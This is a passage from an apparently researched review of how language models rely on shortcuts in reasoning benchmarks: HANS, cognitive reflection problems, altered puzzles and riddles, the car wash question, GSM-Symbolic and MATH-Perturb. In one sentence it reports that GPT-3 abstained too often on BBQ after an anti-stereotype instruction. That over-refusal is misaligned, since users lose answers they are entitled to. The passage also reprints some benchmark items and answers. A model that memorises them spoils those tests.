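|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56 → 99 | 82 → 2 | 69.0 → 50.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97 | 81 → 59 | 86.5 → 78.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 | 81.5 → 77.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100 | 70 → 48 | 83.5 → 74.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 82 → 8 | 39 → 9 | 60.5 → 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 | 80.5 → 77.5 |
| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 60 → 55 | 79.0 → 77.0 |
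| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 39 → 46 | 69.5 → 73.0 |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 | 81.0 → 74.5 |
| CodeLlama | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 | 79.0 → 73.5 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can make models much more prone to the heuristics, because non-entailment accuracy usually fell while entailment accuracy rose. Part of that is again a change in which label the models prefer. But balanced accuracy also fell in nine of the ten models, so label preference doesn't explain the whole loss. The scores of gpt-3.5-turbo, at 8% and 9%, are so far below chance that its step-by-step outputs probably often contained no usable label. Without that model, the average fell by six points.

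The two studies found opposite effects even for GPT-4, which gained slightly on non-entailment problems in Shortcut Suite and lost six points here. The difference in prompts may explain this. A plain request to think step by step lets the model generate its own line of reasoning, whereas these demonstrations prescribe one. Analyzing the subject and verb phrase of each sentence may emphasize how much the sentences share without showing how to use a difference between them. Neither study tested this explanation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that tuning their prompts further might improve the results.

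Their auxiliary-verb task led to a similar warning. Written reasoning tended to raise accuracy on items like the demonstrations but not on out-of-distribution items. Someone who chose a prompt by its score on familiar items would therefore have picked the reasoning prompt without gaining accuracy under distribution shift.

### Shortcuts restated as arguments

Yuan and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and sorted the mistakes into three types. In distraction, the model focuses on irrelevant text. For example, one premise repeated "red is red" five times before the sentence "Look, there's a legend here." The model described the premise as a series of repetitions and concluded that it did not support the hypothesis, "See, there is a well known hero here."

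In disguised comprehension, the model replaces a sentence with a similar one that means something else. For example, a model interpreted "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as "Some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers". It then concluded that "The managers introduced the bankers", although in the original sentence the doctors introduced them.

The third type is logical fallacy, where the argument skips the step that needs justifying and so supports the shortcut's answer without checking it. From "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", a model listed as a fact that the judge knew the lawyer, then used this to conclude that "The judge knew the lawyer" follows. This is the subsequence heuristic written out as an argument. In another example, Gemini Pro described "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" as "syntactically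 identical" to a hypothesis in which the professor does the recommending.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models tend to prefer certain answer labels whatever the question. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) found that step-by-step prompting made this preference stronger. The paper similarly attributes the effect to something like confirmation bias, in which the model builds its reasoning around an answer it already favoured. An alternative prompt reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

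Models that reason less accurately also seem to follow their own reasoning less often. In the auxiliary-verb task, Mueller and colleagues had models write their analysis as Python code, so that a program could check whether the analysis was correct and whether the answer matched it. Models with more accurate analyses also gave answers that matched those analyses more often (a rank correlation of 0.87).

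Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure reasoning quality automatically. They counted a response as inconsistent if a separate inference model gave any two of its steps more than a one-in-three chance of contradicting each other. Most models failed this check more than half the time, but the check is doubtful. With zero-shot reasoning, GPT-4 answered all the non-entailment overlap problems correctly, yet only 11.3% of its responses counted as consistent. A good explanation of such a problem has to mention both the premise and a hypothesis that may conflict with it, which could be enough to trigger the check.

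### Demonstrations that explain the labels

Better examples of reasoning might help a model that writes reasons for the first answer that comes up. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) added a short explanation to each of eight demonstrations. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the explanations after seeing one human-written example per label. Across their test sets, which include HANS and PAWS, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy rose from 62.4% without explanations to 69.7% with them. The other four models also improved.

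The content of the explanations mattered. When He and colleagues swapped explanations between demonstrations so that they no longer matched, accuracy fell below the level reached with no explanations. Human-written explanations were less reliable than generated ones, and lowered the HANS score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 71.0% to 64.3%. Models shown human-written explanations often just repeated the premise and hypothesis in the form "if this, then that".

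Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extended this method so that the model considers the alternatives before it commits itself. It has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, GPT-4o writes an explanation for every possible label, as though that label were correct.
2. The prompt presents all these explanations, followed by the label that is actually correct.
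3. For a new problem, the model writes an argument for each label and then chooses the label with the most valid one.

Here x is the problem, y is a label and r is an explanation. The earlier method chooses the label that maximises p(y | r, x), where r is a single explanation that may already favour one answer. The new method maximises p(y | r₁, …, r_L, x), with one explanation for each of the L labels.

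They tested five models on HANS, PAWS, three rounds of ANLI (problems that people wrote to fool language models) and three other challenge sets. The table gives the mean accuracy on these eight sets and on the two familiar ones, SNLI and QQP, which supplied the demonstrations for most of the tests.

| Model | Shifted, no explanations | Shifted, one explanation | Shifted, every label explained | Familiar, no explanations | Familiar, every label explained |
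|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

Demonstrations that explained every label raised average accuracy on the shifted tests by about 2 to 7 points over plain demonstrations. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gain on HANS, from 73.1% to 85.4%. Four of the five models got worse on familiar data, and their robustness gaps narrowed partly because of that drop.

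The PAWS result calls for more caution, because most PAWS pairs are not duplicates and Honda and Oka don't report results separately for each label. Phi-4 gained 6.5 points on PAWS and lost 10.4 on QQP. A model that had only become more likely to answer "not a duplicate" would show the same pattern. The gains on ANLI and HANS are harder to explain this way, although a shift toward one answer could still contribute.

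Honda and Oka also checked whether the elaborate demonstrations were necessary. These are GPT-4o's mean accuracies over the three ANLI rounds:

| Prompt | Mean accuracy on ANLI |
|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 64.4 |
| One explanation per demonstration | 68.2 |
| Plain demonstrations, "Let's think step by step" | 68.8 |
| The same, plus a request to explore reasons for each label | 68.5 |
| One explanation, majority vote of three answers | 69.0 |
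| Every label explained | 70.9 |

A single sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning recovered about two thirds of the gain. Asking for reasons for each label added nothing more, because GPT-4o often did not follow the request and wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It needed demonstrations of the format. Explaining every label still had an advantage of about two points, but on SNLI it cost almost five times as much per problem as plain demonstrations and took almost five times as long.

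The arguments for each label led GPT-4o to look more closely at details. For example, it used dates in the premise to work out when a football career ended. The arguments also led it to use facts from outside the premise, which the task doesn't allow. In a sample of 100 ANLI problems, it got seven wrong that it had answered correctly with single explanations, three of them because it used outside knowledge. The method also needs a short, fixed list of labels, so it can't be used directly for open-ended questions.

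### The same cues in reasoning models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Shortcut Suite, or of HANS with scores split by label, on the large reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest case is Honda and Oka's test of DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its large reasoning model R1. With plain demonstrations it scored 74.7% on HANS, 13 points below GPT-4o. Demonstrations that explained every label raised its HANS score to 81.7% but lowered its PAWS score from 48.6% to 42.0%. Word overlap evidently still misled the model despite its training on written reasoning.

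*JustLogic* (2025) tested several models, including the much stronger GPT-5.5, on judging whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of argument. Because of how a program generated the problems, the statement usually appears in the paragraph if it is true or false, and usually doesn't if it is uncertain. A simple rule based on word overlap scores 71.8%. When *JustLogic* rescored every model on the problems where this rule can't help, weaker models lost a good deal of accuracy and the strongest lost very little, so GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. GPT-5.5 apparently didn't need the cue much, but the test compares models, not prompts, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning was the reason.

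Longer reasoning doesn't remove a model's reliance on every cue. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on plausible and implausible sentences with one clause inside another. A model that guesses from what usually happens will do well only on the plausible ones. At the fourth level of complexity, on questions of medium difficulty, models without extended reasoning scored 58.4% on plausible sentences and 50.7% on implausible ones, while models with it scored 88.7% and 55.7%. The difference therefore grew from 8 points to 33. On the easy questions at the same level, extended reasoning halved the difference, from 33 points to 16.

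## Psychological tests of fast and deliberate answers

People also give quick wrong answers to questions they could solve with more thought, and psychologists have written problems that provoke such answers. These problems are useful for studying shortcuts because each has a known tempting answer, so an experimenter can tell shortcut errors from other mistakes.

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and takes effort. People use it to calculate, compare options or check a first impression. It is usually more accurate than System 1, but people don't always use it.

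A language model computes each word in a single pass through its network and can't go back during that pass to test an assumption. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares this process to System 1. A model may still be able to do something like System 2 thinking by writing out its steps, because it processes the question and everything it has written so far before each new word. Its text can hold intermediate results, as a notepad does for a person, and every extra word adds another pass of computation. If this is how a model deliberates, a prompt that asks for written steps should encourage deliberation, and one that forbids them should prevent it.

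### Two hundred trick questions

Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, along with 500 people. They excluded 45 people who admitted to using a language model or another aid. Most of the questions were based on the three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which look easier than they are. The original problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so the researchers prepared 50 new versions of each.

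In one problem of the first type, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer is that the camera costs $0.40. But then the potato would cost $1.40 by itself, and the two together $1.80. If c is the price of the camera,

c + (c + 1.00) = 1.40, so c = 0.20

The second type asks, for example, how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. The correct answer is 7 hours, because each person needs 7 hours to make a jacket, but the tempting answer is 4. The third type asks when something that doubles every day fills half a space if it fills the whole space after, say, 60 days. The correct answer is 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30.

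The table shows the share of each kind of answer across all 150 problems, in percent.

| Who answered, and with what prompt | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, plain | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| GPT-4, plain | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 | 2 |

Tempting errors became more common as models improved, then became less common. The smallest models rarely made them because they mostly failed to understand the question. The rate was 21% for a mid-sized GPT-3 model, 70% to 90% for the largest ones, and 15% for ChatGPT-3.5.

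### Requiring and forbidding written steps

GPT-3-davinci-003 never wrote out its reasoning with a plain prompt, but always did when Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". Shortcut errors fell by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23 because other errors rose by 28. Since the prompt names a method, algebra, the gain may not come only from writing more steps.

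The opposite instruction asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-4 had written out some reasoning for about 85% of the problems, and now it wrote none. It gave fewer correct answers and more tempting wrong ones, which suggests that the written steps had helped a little, but it still solved 88% of the problems. ChatGPT-3.5 also stopped explaining, and its accuracy didn't change significantly. Hagendorff and colleagues describe these models as having well-developed intuitions, possibly because their training data included many similar problems.

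The study also included 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have gills. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption 72% of the time, even though it gave the correct fact when asked about it separately. Telling it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its correct answers from 18% to 54%.

This instruction tells the model what kind of trap to expect, like the warnings about misleading features in pictures. All 50 questions contained a false assumption, so the trial couldn't show whether the model would also start objecting to sound questions. GPT-3 made a similar mistake on BBQ, where an instruction against stereotypes led it to abstain too often.

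### What two demonstrations taught

Hagendorff and colleagues also gave GPT-3-davinci-003 solved problems of the same type as the test problem. Two demonstrations raised its accuracy on the jacket problems from 2% to 92%, which looks like a remarkable success for prompting. But a simple formula solves every problem of each type:

| Problem type | Formula that gives the answer | Correct without demonstrations | Correct with demonstrations |
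|---|---|---|---|
| Jackets | Repeat the duration in the question | 2% | 92% with 2 |
| Doubling | Total time minus one unit | 12% | 92% with 7 |
| Prices | (Total price − price difference) / 2 | 0% | About 78% with 30 |

The model needed fewer demonstrations when the formula was simpler. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that repeating the duration is enough to solve the jacket problems. Two smaller GPT-3 models solved some of these without demonstrations, apparently because they tended to repeat the number that occurred most often.

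The two demonstrations may therefore have replaced one shortcut with another. One way to check would be to ask how long 7 people need for 14 jackets. The answer is 14 hours, but a model that had learned to repeat the duration would answer 7. The study included no such problems, so its 92% doesn't show that the model had learned anything about rates of work.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) altered Hagendorff's problems so that such formulas no longer work. They gave the models no demonstrations but asked them to think step by step. In one altered doubling problem, the number of infected people triples every three days and reaches the whole city after 36 days. The models had to work out when 1/27 of the city was infected, which is after 27 days. Five models averaged 86.8% accuracy on the original doubling problems and 53.1% on versions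 like this one.

These versions are harder, which could explain some of the drop. But in another experiment, Ma and colleagues made the problem easier by replacing the doubling with a constant daily increase, and average accuracy was only 12.5%. In about half of the errors, the models followed the original solution.

They also changed the jacket problems so that people walk together instead of working together. If 7 people walking together cover 7 kilometres in 7 hours, then 4 people cover 4 kilometres in 4 hours, so repeating the 7 hours gives the wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original problems to 33.3% on the altered ones.

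OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, did well when the numbers in a problem changed. When the principle changed, it averaged only 10.0%, and most of its errors came from treating the altered problem as the original. Neither its reasoning training nor the request for steps was enough to prevent these errors.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Changing a problem's names and numbers doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can remember the general form of the problem and its solution. Later studies have edited famous puzzles so that the well-known answer is wrong. The shortcut is then to take the familiar wording as a cue and repeat the well-known answer.

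In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 puzzles trivial with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

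Malek and colleagues also produced versions of 64 of the easy puzzles that keep the same logic but change the setting, for example to football fans who switch teams. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Famous puzzle, all 97 | Easy version, all 97 | Easy version, 64 puzzles | Easy version in a new setting, 64 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
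| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

All the models did worse on the easy versions of the 97 puzzles, but the new setting raised every score. The models could evidently solve some of these problems when the wording didn't resemble the original. The best reasoning model, o3, was much less vulnerable than GPT-4o. On the 64-puzzle subset, it did no worse on the easy versions than on the famous ones, where it scored 73%.

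Newer models still make this mistake when they answer quickly. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the correct explanation is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and extended reasoning was off.

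Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 96.0% to 86.0%. The study didn't test whether extended reasoning or a different prompt would have helped.

Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory contributed to both results. But memorising a riddle doesn't make failure on the altered version inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet their scores on the altered versions were more than 50 points apart.

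Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tried to fix the problem with a prompt. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, on which o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%. For five smaller open models, they added instructions to the prompt, such as not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but the best of the five still reached only 56.4%. The new prompts also contained rules about answer format, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to grade.

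They also report that ChatGPT scored 30 points higher with "thinking" than without it. The two scores are identical to those of o3 and GPT-4o, so the comparison seems to be between two differently trained models rather than two prompts.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a new trick question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the short distance draws attention away from the purpose of the trip.

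Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times with the distance set at 100 metres. The model never gave the correct answer, to drive, when the prompt was the plain question or added the role of an expert adviser. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, produced 6 correct answers. Telling the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, produced 17.

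The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, but in terms of the person in the three failures. Stating the goal first seems to have helped the model use something it already knew, but this was a small pilot study with one question and one model.

How well the method works may also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the same four-part structure gave 100 correct answers out of 100 when used alone. Inside two longer prompts written for a real product, it gave 0 and 6 out of 20.

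Another problem is that "drive" can be the right answer for the wrong reason. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, they should walk, but a model that always recommends driving will still say "drive". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore paired 100 everyday questions that have a hidden requirement with nearly identical ones that don't. For each model they calculated

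selectivity = P(C when the requirement applies) − P(C when it doesn't)

where C is the choice that the requirement calls for, such as driving. A model that always chooses C gets a selectivity of 0, even though it answers every question with the requirement correctly. GPT-5.4 chose C in 92% of cases where the requirement applied and 31% where it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, although this figure is somewhat flattering because Li and colleagues had used the same ratings to select the questions.

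One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a larger, less controlled set of questions, but the model's selectivity on the paired questions fell by 0.04. Li and colleagues planned twelve comparisons in advance, testing three prompts on each of four models, and selectivity improved in only one. Jo didn't test a version like the gift card question, so part of the gain in Jo's study could be a general preference for driving.

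The models' probabilities point to a similar problem. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop in tests of seven open models. As the distance grew, the models' preference for walking fell in much the same way for both destinations, although distance should not matter for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the right answer, but mainly because it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

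### Where the comparison with people helps and misleads

The psychological tests are useful because researchers can predict which wrong answer a shortcut will produce. Without a separate count of these tempting errors, the algebra prompt would have looked like a modest improvement, and researchers would have missed the large change in the kind of error.

The comparison is less helpful for explaining how a model reached its answer. When a person solves a trick question, psychologists may take this as a sign of deliberation, but GPT-4 solved most of them without writing any reasoning. Written reasoning need not be deliberate either. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the proof from the original puzzle, found that it no longer ruled out the chameleons all becoming the same colour, and answered "yes". It never showed how they could become the same colour, which was all the easy puzzle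 required.

The tempting wrong answer can also differ between people and models. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 people, who scored 50.5% on the real ones and 80.5% on the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the real ones. People tend to read a question literally and miss the trick, while the models often answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. A model's fast answer seems to depend more on what usually follows similar text than on what a person would find easy. A test designed around human errors may therefore miss the shortcuts a model uses.

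Researchers also disagree somewhat about which answers should count as errors. Hagendorff and colleagues note that in ordinary conversation it can be reasonable to overlook a small mistake in a question and answer what the speaker meant. Similarly, "How is this possible?" suggests a hidden catch, so it makes sense to look for one in most riddles. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether each question needed a trick. The people in their study saw the same misleading wording and usually gave the literal answer.

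## Altered problems and reworded prompts

The researchers who altered famous puzzles did so to make the well-known answer wrong. Others have altered ordinary mathematics problems without trying to mislead the model, for example by changing only the numbers, to see how much its score depends on the exact text. A lower score on the altered problems can have quite different causes.

A model may do worse on altered problems because it memorised the originals, which made its score on them too high. In that case, altering problems should lower its accuracy on those from its training data but not on similar ones from elsewhere. The model may instead have weak skill, so that extra steps or larger numbers cause more mistakes. Or it may rely on a cue, for example by subtracting whenever a sentence sets some items apart from the rest, which should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. A prompt might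 discourage the model from relying on a cue, but it can't make up for weak skill unless it supplies a method the model can follow.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They set conditions on the variables to keep each problem sensible. In a problem about sharing pencils among friends, for example, the number of pencils must be divisible by the number of friends. They generated 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems.

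GSM-Symbolic also makes some problems longer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate drops after ten minutes. A longer version adds a second drop in the rate, and the longest also adds a discount for bills above $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

The prompt contained eight ordinary GSM8K demonstrations with worked steps. The table gives accuracy for six of the 25 models.

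| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

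New names and numbers lowered most models' scores, but usually not by much. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to the originals, while changing the numbers lowered them more. A model that had memorised problems word for word would probably have done worse with new names too.

The added clauses caused much larger losses in the small models. Weak skill is the obvious explanation, since these problems are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect pattern matching here too, because accuracy falls faster with each added clause while the number of steps grows steadily. But they note that a clause needn't add exactly one step. The discount clause, for example, requires the model to work out the bill, compare it with $10 and reduce it. Demonstrations with one added clause did not help with problems that had two.

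### Whether the drop is real

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although a score on so few problems is uncertain. Mathstral 7B, for example, solved 80 of the originals. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Mathstral's average on the new versions, 74.0%, is inside that interval.

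Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. The objection treats each answer as a toss of a biased coin. If Gemma 2 9B had a 79.1% chance on every problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0, so the spread between sets isn't surprising. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that tossing a coin is the wrong comparison, because anyone who understands a problem should also solve it with the names changed:

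P(solves the renamed problem | solved the original) = 1

Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard. That is good evidence that the model is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the cause is memorization, weak skill or reliance on a cue.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. They compared each original with its own variants, using a model of this form:

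log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and u is the template's difficulty. The effect b was significant in only eight of the 20 models, even before correcting for multiple tests.

They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. To account for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem, which roughly measures how many digits a model has to handle. With that measure included, the effect of the new version was no longer significant in four of the eight models, so part of what had looked like memorisation was probably weak arithmetic.

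Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the eight models. One reworded the worked solutions, and another put them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two asked for a Python function, which an interpreter ran. In five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant with any of the four prompts.

That didn't always help. Llama 3 8B became much less accurate with both reworded prompts and often gave no answer. The result for phi-2 is easier to interpret. Its accuracy still fell when it wrote its solutions in words, but not when it wrote code. One would expect this if phi-2 had trouble with the arithmetic, because the interpreter did the arithmetic when it wrote code.

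For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the loss appeared only with the original GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers accounted for little of it. Długosz and colleagues attribute the loss to patterns learned in training, although they can't rule out sensitivity to format. They tested no models larger than 30 billion parameters or newer than those in the original study.

### An irrelevant clause, and demonstrations that ignore it

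The largest losses in GSM-Symbolic came from adding an irrelevant clause to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turn such remarks into operations, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. Reliance on a cue would produce this kind of repeated, specific error.

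They tried two kinds of demonstration that should have made clear how to treat the irrelevant clause. In one trial, all eight demonstrations were solved versions of the test problem without the irrelevant clause. In the other, they were different problems that each contained an irrelevant clause, with solutions that ignored it. Neither kind recovered the loss in the main comparison. With the second kind, Llama 3 8B performed about the same and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Shi and colleagues had recovered 4.4 points on GSM-IC with a similar demonstration, so the benefit was small at best in both studies.

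Some weaker models did much better when they saw eight solved versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues find this notable but don't explain it. A model could get these problems right by repeating the demonstrated calculation with the new numbers, without considering the extra clause. If the weaker models did this, the demonstrations gave them a second shortcut that happened to work.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many of the supposed errors are reasonable answers to unclear questions. A reader could reasonably assume that a problem mentions small kiwis because they affect the answer. The original NoOp problems were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 of 945. One rejected clause said that the same bags held a different weight last season.

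The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all the clauses, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. With only the 117 approved clauses, it was between 0 and 2 points and not significant for any model. The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the 2024 version of GPT-4o that it tested also lost almost nothing on the approved clauses, so the result is better evidence about the test than about progress since 2024.

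A clause that looks relevant is both tempting and unclear, so the filter may also have removed the most tempting clauses. A second auditor kept 36% of the clauses, compared with the first auditor's 12%, and the two agreed poorly on which to keep. The drop was close to zero with either auditor's selection.

Unclear wording doesn't explain every error. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off and gave last year's total. If unclear wording were the only cause, showing the models eight example solutions that ignored clauses like the one about last year's prices should have prevented the errors, but it didn't for Llama 3 8B or Phi-3. No one appears to have repeated that test on models from 2025 or 2026.

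### Changes that require a new method

The templates keep the method of solution the same. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes problems where the method changes. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and wrote two versions of each with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves one version, but the other needs a harder method.

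For example, one original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others. There are 720 ordered choices, and 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the harder version in 10 of 20 attempts, and some of its errors came from reducing the problem to the original and answering 1/12.

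Huang and colleagues tested 18 models with a step-by-step prompt, first without a demonstration and then with the original problem and its solution as one. These are five of them:

| Model | Original | Same method | New method | Same method, with demonstration | New method, with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
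| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 77.1 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 10.8 |

This design makes memorised problems easy to spot because some originals come from MATH's training portion and others from its test portion. MetaMath 13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training originals and 5.2% of the test originals. On altered versions that keep the original solution method, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so the gap shrank from about 27 points to half a point. For o1-mini, the two portions differed by only about a point on the originals.

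The drop on new-method problems is harder to interpret because these problems are more difficult by design, so some of the drop must reflect weak skill. After reading only 20 wrong answers, Huang and colleagues roughly estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorisation. They counted an error as memorisation when the model applied the original method without checking that it still fitted. Only one response, from a much smaller model, was identical to the response to the original problem. Familiar wording leads the model to reuse the original method, which is closer to relying on a cue than to recalling an answer.

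With the demonstration, GPT-4o solved 41 new-method problems that it had failed before, but failed 31 that it had solved. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading solution. Some could be due to chance, though, since Claude's results on the round-table problem varied between attempts with the same prompt. Rerunning identical prompts and counting how many answers change would separate the two causes.

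Overall, the related example was still better than an unrelated one. When the demonstration was a random problem from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-4o scored 37.3% on the new-method problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.9%. Huang and colleagues did not try telling the models that the demonstrated method might no longer apply. The newest model they tested dates from December 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the demonstration test on later models.

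### Worked plans and taller stacks

A demonstration can also teach a method that works for problems of any size. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used Blocksworld to test whether models pick up such a method. Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. In their simplest problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order.

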